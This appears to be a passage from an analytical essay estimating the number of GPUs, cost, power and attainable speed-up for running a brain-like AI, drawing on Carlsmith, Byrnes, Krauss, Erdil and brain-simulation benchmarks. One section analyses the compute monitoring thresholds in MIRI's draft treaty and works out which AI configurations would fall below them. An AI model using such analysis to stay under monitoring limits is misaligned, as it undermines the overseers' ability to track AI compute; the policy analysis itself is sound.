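| Peak FLOP/s, 8-bit, dense blocks | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ |
| Peak FLOP/s, 32-bit, ordinary arithmetic | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 24 | 32 | 80 | 288 |
| Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.35 | 19.2 |
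| Power of the card (watts) | 450 | 575 | 700 | 1,800 |

The first two rows show the speeds of the tensor cores, circuits that only multiply dense blocks of numbers and add the results. Byrnes and his critics use 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the RTX 4090, which is the speed of its ordinary arithmetic units, so a program that suits the tensor cores could run twice as fast as they assumed.

A program whose work doesn't come in dense blocks of arithmetic gains little from expensive hardware. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 is slower than either gaming card, and Rubin is only about 1.6 times as fast as an RTX 4090. This matters because nobody knows whether a brain-like AI's algorithm would consist of such blocks.

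Manufacturers often advertise higher numbers than these. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but according to a footnote in its data sheet, the speed is half that "without sparsity". The higher rating applies when the chip can skip zeros that occur in a fixed, regular pattern. A brain's missing connections are irregular, so the lower rating is safer to use.

The ratings for Rubin are also less settled than the others. In June 2026, a preliminary NVIDIA data sheet listed Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, which the company later reduced to 19.2. The 1,800-watt figure comes from the same data sheet and applies to a system with four of the chips.

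Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory, the same as the previous generation, Blackwell Ultra. An AI that needs a lot of memory would therefore take as many of the new cards as the old ones.

### What the cards cost

The price of an H100 depends on the seller. A Chinese seller asked 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 machine in September 2026, according to *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* from SMM, a firm that tracks market prices. SMM warned that one quote is weak evidence about the market as a whole. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* equates a rental price of 84,000 yuan per machine per month with about 14.58 yuan per card per hour, which implies eight cards in each machine. At seven yuan to the dollar, the seller was asking about $60,000 per card. That is twice the $30,000 assumed earlier for the card alone, but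 it includes a share of the rest of the machine.

Rental prices for the H100 are easier to find. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 per card-hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The cloud company Nebius raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The five-year contract in SMM's report works out at about $2.08 per card-hour.

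The purchase price and the rental price are roughly consistent. A $60,000 card that runs continuously for three years costs $2.28 an hour, plus some electricity.

Computing power became more expensive during 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that show rents since January up 35% for the H100 and up 120% and 160% for two newer cards. Gaming cards also rose in price. The RTX 5090 has a list price of $1,999, but by November the cheapest one at a large American retailer cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. In Germany the price had started to fall by the end of that month, from peaks of well over €8,000 to €7,176, according to Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026).

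### Carlsmith's central estimate on H100s

Suppose an AI needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the amount Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough, and stores 100 gigabytes, Byrnes's upper limit for what a person has learned. If it reads everything it knows ten times a second, it moves 10¹² bytes per second. At 30% utilisation, the three ratios for an H100 are:

- arithmetic: 10¹⁵ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3) = 3.4 cards
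- storage: 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 cards
- data traffic: 10¹² ÷ (3.35 × 10¹²) = 0.3 cards

Arithmetic binds, and the AI needs four cards.

Now suppose it stores one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes. If each synapse receives one spike per second and the program reads a byte each time, the traffic is 10¹⁴ bytes per second:

- arithmetic: 3.4 cards, as before
- storage: 100,000 ÷ 80 = 1,250 cards
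- data traffic: 10¹⁴ ÷ (3.35 × 10¹²) = 30 cards

The same AI now needs 1,250 cards and would use less than 0.3% of the arithmetic that they could do.

The rest of the machine, the network and the cooling use electricity as well as the cards. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin chips on a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip, about 40% more than the chip's own 1,800 watts. Older air-cooled sites tend to be less efficient, so a reasonable allowance for an H100 is 1.4 kilowatts, double the card's own rating. Four H100s then need 5.6 kilowatts, 280 times the power of a human brain. They cost $240,000 to buy at $60,000 each, or about $11 an hour to rent at $2.74 an hour each.

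### From two cards to 34 million

The same calculation gives the following results for the main estimates:

| FLOP/s needed | Memory | H100 cards | Binding ratio | Power with cooling | Purchase price | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes's ceiling) | 100 GB | 2 | Storage | 2.8 kW | $120,000 | $5.50 |
| | 100 TB | 1,250 | Storage | 1.75 MW | $75 million | $3,400 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 100 GB | 4 | Arithmetic | 5.6 kW | $240,000 | $11 |
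| | 100 TB | 1,250 | Storage | 1.75 MW | $75 million | $3,400 |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 100 GB | 338 | Arithmetic | 470 kW | $20 million | $930 |
| | 100 TB | 1,250 | Storage | 1.75 MW | $75 million | $3,400 |
| 10¹⁸ (roadmap, spiking network) | 100 GB | 3,371 | Arithmetic | 4.7 MW | $200 million | $9,200 |
| | 100 TB | 3,371 | Arithmetic | 4.7 MW | $200 million | $9,200 |
| 10²² (roadmap, electrophysiology) | 100 GB | 34 million | Arithmetic | 47 GW | $2 trillion | $92 million |
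| | 100 TB | 34 million | Arithmetic | 47 GW | $2 trillion | $92 million |

If the AI needs 100 terabytes, the cost is the same whether it needs 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because the cards required for storage can already do about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 30% utilisation. Byrnes's ceiling and the top of Carlsmith's range are both below that level, so for a large-memory AI the dispute over memory matters far more than the dispute over operations per synapse.

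With 100 gigabytes, however, storage is the limiting factor only in the first row, and only by a small margin. If engineers could compress that AI's knowledge to 80 gigabytes, it would fit on a single H100.

The 1.75 megawatts in the large-memory rows is the power the site must be able to supply. The cards would normally draw less because nearly all their arithmetic units would be idle.

The bottom four rows combine FLOP/s from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap with memory sizes that don't come from it. The roadmap gives 8,000 terabytes for a spiking network, which would take 100,000 H100s to store, about 30 times as many as the arithmetic requires. Memory traffic would also be much heavier for the spiking network. Its program updates every synapse 1,000 times a second, so even with only 10¹⁴ one-byte synapses it would read 10¹⁷ bytes per second, which would use the full memory bandwidth of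 about 30,000 cards. For the electrophysiological model, the roadmap's 10,000 terabytes would take 125,000 cards, far fewer than the 34 million needed for arithmetic.

Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for a human brain has more evenly balanced computing and memory needs. Running 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would take about 34,000 H100s, and holding 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes in memory would take 12,500 to 37,500. Renting enough cards to meet both needs would cost roughly $92,000 to $103,000 an hour.

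### Other cards and other assumptions

Using a different card changes the count by a factor of about 25 at most:

| FLOP/s and memory | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴, 100 GB | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10¹⁵, 100 GB | 21 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 10¹⁷, 100 GB | 2,018 | 1,592 | 338 | 84 |
| 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷, 100 TB | 4,167 | 3,125 | 1,250 | 348 |
| 10¹⁸, either memory | 20,178 | 15,911 | 3,371 | 834 |
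| 10²², either memory | 202 million | 159 million | 34 million | 8.3 million |

One Rubin chip is enough for Carlsmith's central estimate if the AI needs little memory. The chip and its share of the site's cooling and other equipment would use 2.5 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle.

Even using its tensor cores, a single RTX 4090 at 30% utilisation would deliver only half of Byrnes's ceiling of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

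Gaming cards can be cheaper to rent than data-centre cards for the same arithmetic. SMM reports a price of 1.92 yuan (about $0.27) per hour for an RTX 4090 on a Chinese platform. At that price, the 21 cards needed for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost less than $6 an hour, compared with $11 for four H100s. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists an RTX 5090 for as little as $0.14 an hour, but that is the single cheapest offer, and a customer could not count on finding 16 cards at that price. But gaming cards have slower links between them. NVIDIA gives 900 gigabytes per second for the direct connection between H100s and 128 for PCIe Gen5, the standard connection an RTX 5090 uses.

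Utilisation could change the results more than the choice of card does. CerebroSim, the whole-brain simulation on a Chinese supercomputer, achieved about 1% utilisation. At that rate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 102 H100s instead of four, and the rent would rise from $11 to $280 an hour. Most of the small-memory rows would rise by a factor of about 30. The large-memory rows for 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would not change, because their cards have enough spare computing power even at 1% utilisation.

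A program that couldn't use the tensor cores at all would have a similar problem. Using only the H100's ordinary units, it would need 50 cards to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, even at 30% utilisation.

Lower precision would reduce the number of chips needed for arithmetic. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are good enough, and an H100 does twice as much arithmetic at 8 bits, so two cards would be enough for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. On Rubin the gain is more than fourfold, which would reduce the number of chips needed for 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from 84 to 20. But the large-memory rows already assume one byte per synapse, so 8-bit arithmetic wouldn't lower the figures in those rows.

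Sharing the cards among many copies with the same synaptic strengths would greatly reduce the cost of each copy. The 1,250 H100s that store a 100-terabyte AI could do the arithmetic for about 370 copies if each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would reduce the cost per copy from $3,400 an hour to about $9. If each needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the same cards could run about 3,700 copies for less than $1 an hour each.

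### Why power estimates disagree by a factor of a billion

In a 2015 essay, the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the storage and processing ability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses. A brain uses about 10 watts, so by his reckoning computers were a trillion times less efficient. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency. At three years per doubling, thinking machines would be about 120 years away, unless engineers fundamentally changed how computers work.

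Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, tried to work out what Krauss must have assumed. Computers in use at the time took an average of about 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per operation:

10 terawatts ÷ 25 nanojoules = 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second

That is more than most published estimates for the brain. Sandberg found only one estimate in the same range among those collected in the 2008 roadmap, and it came from an author who thought the brain might compute with individual protein molecules. If Krauss had graphics cards in mind, at about one nanojoule per operation, the implied figure would be even higher, at 10²². Sandberg pointed out that graphics cards could already transcribe speech fairly well, which seems incompatible with a card having only a hundred-billionth of the brain's capacity.

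Much of Krauss's result comes from the choice of computer. The best gaming card that Sandberg mentions, the Titan X, used 0.04 nanojoules per operation at its peak, about 600 times less than the average computer of the day. The H100 uses about 0.0007 nanojoules at its peak, or 0.005 when cooling, other equipment and 30% utilisation are counted. Even if the brain performed 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, matching it on H100s would take about 1.9 gigawatts, the output of a couple of large power stations and around 5,000 times less than Krauss's 10 terawatts. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a small memory are enough, the power falls to 5.6 kilowatts, nearly two billion times less than he claimed.

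Krauss's timetable has the same weakness. It assumes that energy efficiency doubles every three years, but Sandberg cites historical data showing that it doubled every 1.57 years. At that rate, 40 doublings would take 63 years. More importantly, an AI doesn't have to be as efficient as a brain to be useful, so it doesn't need all 40 doublings.

Sandberg's wider objection was that choosing a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". Estimating operations from the brain's energy use produces much lower numbers. In 1989 Ralph Merkle divided 10 watts by the energy a spike uses to jump from one gap in an axon's insulation to the next, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. He got 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second and from that estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

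Karlheinz Meier accounted for all 20 watts of the brain's power in a similar way. He assumed that 10¹¹ neurons each fire once per second at 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike, which uses 10 watts, and that 10¹⁵ synapses each receive one signal per second at 10⁻¹⁴ joules per signal, which uses the other 10. An H100 at its peak uses about 70 times as much energy for one arithmetic operation as Meier assumed for one synaptic signal, so by this comparison it is much less energy-efficient than a brain, but nowhere near a trillion times less.

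Sandberg also doubted that an AI would need as much computation as a brain for the same task. A person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, because human thought is slow and represents information in a very roundabout way, while a computer takes microseconds. He argued that unless human thinking happens to be the best or easiest way to produce intelligence, the brain's energy use shows only that a system can be that efficient. However, computers are unusually well suited to sorting, so the example doesn't show how much computation an AI would save on harder kinds of thinking.

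### The 200-kilowatt brain

A much smaller disagreement in an online discussion came from the same source. One participant started from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and assumed that existing hardware performs 5 × 10⁹ operations per joule, a figure he had taken from a list of supercomputers:

10¹⁵ ÷ (5 × 10⁹) = 200,000 watts

A critic replied that this was about a thousand times too high. An A100, the data-centre card that preceded the H100, can perform more than 10¹⁵ simple integer operations per second at its peak and uses 250 watts, which works out to about 5 × 10¹² operations per joule. The first participant agreed that the graphics card was the better comparison. He suspected that most of the difference came from the type of work, because the card is very efficient at multiplying blocks of numbers, while the supercomputers' ratings covered a wider range of calculations.

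The critic's 250 watts is for one chip running at full speed on ideal work, without cooling or the rest of the machine. With those included, and with H100s at 30% utilisation, the AI would need 5.6 kilowatts. That is about 22 times the critic's figure and 1/36 of the original 200 kilowatts, so the original figure is far too high for a program made of dense blocks. It is about right for a program that spends its time looking up scattered synapses. At CerebroSim's 1% utilisation, an H100 performs only about 7 × 10⁹ operations per joule, nearly as few as the supercomputers on the list, and the AI would need about 140 kilowatts.

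Either way, electricity is a small part of the cost. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the power for one H100 costs about $0.14 an hour, or 5% of the rent. Even 200 kilowatts would cost only $20 an hour, less than many workers earn. A developer can therefore afford to run an AI that uses hundreds of times as much power as a brain, provided the cards themselves are affordable. Krauss's 10 terawatts would cost $1 billion an hour, which would make energy the deciding factor.

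### Can an AI work for $25 an hour?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the most detailed argument that running a human-equivalent AI will stay too expensive. They wrote their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, which also published Carlsmith's report. The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps that they thought had to happen by 2043, and got a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by then.

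One of those steps is that the cost of running the AI falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent, which they give a 16% chance. They estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, and think it 80% likely that an AI would need within four orders of magnitude of that. They also estimate that current hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and expect hardware improvements to narrow that gap by at most about two orders of magnitude within 15 years.

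Their hardware figure of about five orders of magnitude holds up well. At $2.74 an hour each, $25 an hour rents nine H100s, which deliver about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 30% utilisation. Running 10²⁰ FLOP/s would cost about $920,000 an hour. To meet their target of $25 an hour, the price would have to fall by a factor of 37,000, or 370,000 for 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Their forecast of future hardware is also reasonable so far. Between the H100, released in 2022, and Rubin in 2026, 8-bit arithmetic per watt improved about 3.4-fold. At that rate, it would improve about a hundredfold in 15 years, which matches the two orders of magnitude they allow. But 16-bit arithmetic per watt improved only about 1.6-fold, which would lead to less than a sixfold gain over 15 years. Better chips also don't guarantee cheaper computing, since rents rose in 2026.

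Their estimate for the brain is much more doubtful. It is 1,000 to 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range and 100,000 to a million times his central figure. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, the top of the range they consider most likely.

A rough reconstruction shows that their 16% depends heavily on the brain estimate. If hardware becomes a hundred times cheaper, $25 an hour will buy 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The reconstruction centres the AI's computing requirement on the middle of their brain estimate, spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the surrounding eight orders of magnitude, and puts 10% in each tail. This gives about a 19% chance that the AI needs less than 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, close to their 16%. Centring the same distribution on Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s raises the chance to about 74%.

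That change alone would raise their overall probability from 0.4% to just under 2%. Building enough chips, which they give a 46% chance, would also be easier if the AI needed less computing power. Even if that step were certain, the total would be only about 4%. Most of their pessimism comes from the other eight steps, such as inventing the algorithms, building cheap robots and avoiding wars, so a lower estimate for the brain weakens their argument about cost but doesn't refute their conclusion.

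An AI that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and little memory would already cost less than half of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's limit of $25 an hour. With 100 terabytes of memory, it would cost about 137 times the limit, unless many copies shared the same cards. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders express the AI's needs in FLOP/s, but if it has to store every synapse, the price of memory could keep it above $25 an hour even if Byrnes is right about how much arithmetic it needs.

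### The 16-card limit in MIRI's draft agreement

The number of cards also determines whether an inspector would notice the AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would put groups of AI chips under international monitoring if they exceed the equivalent of 16 H100s. That is 15,824 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, slightly less than the 15,840 trillion quoted in *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*. Exceeding 1,280 gigabytes of memory would also trigger monitoring. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have fast enough links between their machines, or work together over a network.

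| One copy at human speed | H100 cards | Compared with the limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 100 GB | 2 | One eighth |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 100 GB | 4 | One quarter |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 100 GB | 338 | 21 times |
| 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 100 TB | 1,250 | 78 times |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, either memory | 3,371 | 211 times |

Sixteen H100s at 30% utilisation can do 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a human-equivalent AI could run below the limit if it needed no more than that and fitted in 1,280 gigabytes. Carlsmith's central estimate of the compute needed is well below that figure. Whether the AI would fit in memory depends on how much it has to store, which Byrnes and Cannell dispute. An AI that needed 100 terabytes would far exceed the separate memory limit even at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a speed that would not breach the limit on its own.

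Several AIs that need little memory could run together below the limit. If each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, there is enough computing power for four. If each needs 10¹⁴, Byrnes's ceiling, there is enough for 47 at 30% utilisation. The earlier figure of 160 assumed peak speed. If each copy needs its own 100 gigabytes, only 12 fit in memory.

A few newer chips are enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s. The draft measures a chip by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. Rated on 8-bit arithmetic, one Rubin counts as almost nine H100s, so two exceed the limit. Rated on 16-bit arithmetic, it takes four. By either rating, a single Rubin is below the limit and could run one small-memory AI at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The same AI would need 16 RTX 5090s. If the treaty counts gaming cards as AI chips, a group would need 38 of them to exceed the limit, based on the fastest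 dense ratings NVIDIA gives for the card.

The draft would also monitor any training run that uses more than 10²² operations in total, which might cover an AI too small to fall under the previous limit. If inspectors counted a brain-like AI's learning on the job as training, an AI running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on its four cards would pass 10²² operations after 116 days. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it would take a little over three years.

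## Running one copy faster than a human thinks

An AI running at a speed-up factor of k = 10 does ten seconds of human thinking every second. Its arithmetic and memory traffic per second rise tenfold, and its power use rises with them, but it needs no more memory capacity.

The energy for an hour of thought also stays roughly constant, because the machine draws k times the power for 1/k of the time:

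energy per hour of thought = (k × power at human speed) × (1 hour ÷ k)

For an AI that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at human speed and stores 100 gigabytes, the number of H100 cards rises almost exactly in step with k:

| k | FLOP/s | H100 cards | Power with cooling | Rent per hour | Rent per hour of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | 4 | 5.6 kW | $11 | $11 |
| 10 | 10¹⁶ | 34 | 48 kW | $93 | $9 |
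| 100 | 10¹⁷ | 338 | 470 kW | $930 | $9 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 3,371 | 4.7 MW | $9,200 | $9 |

An hour of thought costs slightly more at human speed than at faster speeds, only because the AI needs 3.4 cards and has to occupy four. At ten times human speed (k = 10), the AI needs more cards than the 16 allowed under MIRI's draft treaty.

All four rows assume 30% utilisation, which becomes less realistic as k rises. At k = 1,000, each card holds only about 30 megabytes of the AI and has to exchange results with the others far more often.

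### Spare speed in a large-memory AI

An AI that stores a byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses needs 1,250 H100s just to hold its 100 terabytes. Those cards can read far more data than one copy needs at human speed:

1,250 cards × 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second

If each synapse receives one spike per second, the AI reads 10¹⁴ bytes per second. The same cards could therefore run it about 42 times faster than a human thinks before they ran out of bandwidth. Their arithmetic speed sets a higher limit, k = 370 for an AI that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

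| k | H100 cards | Rent per hour | Rent per hour of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | $3,400 | $3,400 |
| 10 | 1,250 | $3,400 | $340 |
| 42 | 1,250 | $3,400 | $82 |
| 100 | 2,986 | $8,200 | $82 |
| 1,000 | 29,851 | $82,000 | $82 |

Running this AI at human speed is therefore the most expensive option per hour of thought. Running it faster spreads the cost of the cards over more thought. Sharing the cards among identical copies would do the same, but running faster also works for a single AI that keeps learning. It would save less on energy than on rent, since lightly used cards draw less power than busy ones.

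The 42-fold limit depends on the card, not the size of the AI. An H100 can read its entire memory about 42 times per second, so a program that reads each synapse once per second of thought can run at up to 42 times human speed (k = 42). Storing seven bytes per synapse instead of one would take seven times as many cards and seven times as much memory traffic, so the limit would stay the same. The limit is also about 42 for an RTX 4090, and newer cards raise it only a little, to about 56 for an RTX 5090 and 67 for a Rubin chip.

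How much faster than a human the 1,250 cards could run the AI depends on how the program works. If it updated every synapse 1,000 times per second of thought, the cards would run it 24 times slower than a human thinks. If the AI needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to think at human speed, the cards would have enough arithmetic capacity to run it at only 3.7 times that speed (k = 3.7).

A detailed emulation has the same problem. With five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron, the neurons alone take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The human-brain model of Zanichelli and colleagues would fit in the memory of 12,500 to 37,500 H100s. At their peak speed in ordinary arithmetic, those H100s would reach only k = 1.7 to 5, even if updating the synapses took no time.

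### Delay between chips

More cards add arithmetic and bandwidth, but they don't make a message travel faster. Many programs have to work in steps, where each step needs results from the one before. That sets a limit on speed:

highest k = step length in human time ÷ shortest time the machine takes per step

If the algorithm needs a step every millisecond of human time, then at k = 1,000 each step can take at most one microsecond (a millionth of a second). The cards have to finish their calculations and exchange the results within that time.

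*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to speed up one brain simulation and gives typical delays. A message sent over InfiniBand, a common type of connection between computers in a data centre, takes about 5 microseconds on an older link and 0.5 on a modern one. Starting a small program on a GPU took at least 2.5 microseconds on one machine the paper cites, and the simulator GeNN starts four such programs in each simulation step.

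Larger calculations take longer still. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil reports that an A100 data-centre card needs about 4.5 microseconds to multiply even small blocks of numbers, and about 100 to do so at close to its peak efficiency. If each of these delays occurs once per step, the highest possible speeds are:

| Delay in each step | Steps of 0.1 ms | Steps of 1 ms | Steps of 10 ms |
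|---|---|---|---|
| Modern link, 0.5 microseconds | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Smallest block multiplication, 4.5 microseconds | 22 | 220 | 2,200 |
| Older link, 5 microseconds | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Four GPU program starts, 10 microseconds | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Efficient block multiplication, 100 microseconds | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The last row is a problem for the estimate of 3,371 cards at k = 1,000, which assumed that each card works fairly efficiently. GPUs like the A100 would need steps of about 100 milliseconds to work that efficiently. Nobody knows what step length a brain-like AI would need. Simulations of neurons often use steps of 0.1 milliseconds, but a program that implements the brain's methods without simulating neurons might need far fewer steps.

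The distance signals must travel also affects how fast a copy can run. According to *Brain Efficiency*, the fastest signals in the brain travel at about 100 metres per second, while signals in wires travel at about half the speed of light, or 1.5 million times faster. A brain signal crosses ten centimetres in a millisecond. A signal in a wire crosses a 100-metre hall in about 0.7 microseconds, which is only 1,500 times faster than the brain signal's crossing. A machine with thousands of cards therefore loses most of the advantage of its faster signals because it is much larger than a brain.

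### Brain circuits that run faster than real time

The best measurements come from a model of the cortex under one square millimetre of surface, which Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It has 77,169 simple integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses, and runs in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. At first, computers took several minutes to simulate one second. Research groups then competed to run it faster, and Senk and colleagues collected the results up to 2023. The 2026 result comes from *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*.

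| Year | Hardware | Speed compared with real time | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 computers with ordinary processors | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | One V100 data-centre card | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2022 | Two computers with ordinary processors | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | 345 FPGA nodes | 4 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 | 3.7 | 0.074 |
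| 2023 | 35 FPGA boards | 20 | 0.048 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 22.7 | 0.013 |

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The energy figures aren't fully comparable because the 2026 figure covers only the chips, while the figure for the 35 FPGA boards includes external memory and other parts.

Simulating a neuronal network faster than real time doesn't require specialised hardware. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) did this on a single conventional computer node, with every synapse represented explicitly.

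The 2026 record shows how delay limits speed. Four chips ran at 22.7 times real time, completing each step in 4.4 microseconds, but doubling the hardware to eight chips lowered the speed to 15.6 times. The chips run more than 35,000 parallel threads, so each thread already has little to calculate, processing an average of 2.7 synapses per step. Delivering the spikes takes the most time, and every core has to wait for the slowest to finish.

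The Graphcore chips are fast partly because each core has its own memory, which it can reach almost immediately. But the four chips together have less than 4 gigabytes of this memory, and the model would not fit on fewer chips. At the same ratio of chips to synapses, 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 1.3 million chips. Spikes would have to travel through a much larger network, so the combined machine might run much slower than 22.7 times real time. The whole-brain simulation by Lu and colleagues, on 14,012 GPUs, was at least 65 times slower than real time.

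Neuroscientists would like simulations to run at 100 times real time, because learning and development take hours or days. That would leave one microsecond for each step. Senk and colleagues extrapolated from past chip improvements and expect ordinary processors and GPUs to struggle to reach even ten times real time without major advances in algorithms. They consider 100 times plausible for specialised designs if the links between chips also improve.

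A system called BrainScaleS runs about 10,000 times faster than biology. It gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, which imitates the neuron's voltage directly. However, Senk and colleagues report that only a scaled-down version of the cortex model fits on it. A second-generation chip has 131,072 synapses, so 10¹⁴ synapses would take more than 700 million chips.

These speeds might not carry over to an AI that learns. The cortex model's synapses are fixed, and a simulator can pass the benchmark's accuracy tests even if it replaces each synapse's own strength with one average value for each group of neurons. The 345 FPGA nodes also regenerated connections during the run, but an AI couldn't regenerate strengths it had learned.

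#### A fly's brain at variable speed

Simulations of fruit flies use the wiring of a real nervous system, which is irregular. Wang, Theilman and colleagues fitted a model of a whole fly brain onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips (*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, 2025). The model has about 140,000 neurons. They combined synapses that join the same pair of neurons, which reduced 50 million synapses to 15 million connections. Some neurons have around 10,000 connections while most have far fewer, which makes it hard to divide the work evenly among the chips.

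The speed of this simulation depends heavily on how active the brain is. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) lists speeds from about 18 times faster than real time to almost six times slower. The conventional software that Wang and colleagues used as a reference runs 4.4 to 14 times slower than real time.

Ye used one inexpensive FPGA to simulate an even larger network, the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, which has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. When the simulated fly saw images of handwritten digits, the chip took an average of 87 milliseconds to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity. When it saw a completely white image for a long time, the average rose to 108 milliseconds, slightly slower than real time. An AI that processed only the spikes that arrived would also slow down whenever its network became more active, unless it had spare hardware.

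In both fly models, every spike arrives 1.8 milliseconds after it is sent. Chips would therefore need to exchange spikes only once every 1.8 milliseconds of simulated time, even if they calculated in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. If the delay of a modern link were the only limit, k could reach 3,600. Chips running the cortex model would have to exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, because some of its spikes arrive that soon.

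### Transistors and neurons

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that machines could run human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even unusually fast neurons spike only about a hundred times. Suppose it takes 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike:

10⁹ switches per second ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 spikes per second = 10,000

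Erdil had criticised this type of comparison the year before. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times per second, but the GPU does almost nothing useful in one tick. On an A100, even reading from the nearest cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) takes about 30 ticks. The smallest block multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks, and an efficient one takes 100 microseconds, or about 140,000 ticks.

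These delays add up in a language model, which has to finish one layer of its network before starting the next. Erdil assumes 100 layers with two multiplications each:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

The model can then produce only 50 tokens per second in sequence, however many users it serves in parallel. Erdil estimates that this is about 20 words per second, compared with perhaps one for a person typing quickly. That is roughly a 20-fold advantage, far below 10,000-fold. His figures describe hardware from around 2024, and a model with fewer layers or a chip with shorter delays would be faster.

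Speed also depends on how good the answer has to be. A smaller model produces tokens faster but may fail at harder problems. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only with far more computing time, and it took a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to play Garry Kasparov at normal speed.

For these reasons, Erdil prefers to compare the total computation that humans and AIs do. That is a good measure of how much work a large group of AIs could do, but not of how quickly one of them could finish a long chain of reasoning. A thousand copies at human speed can't replace one copy at k = 1,000 if each step depends on the last.

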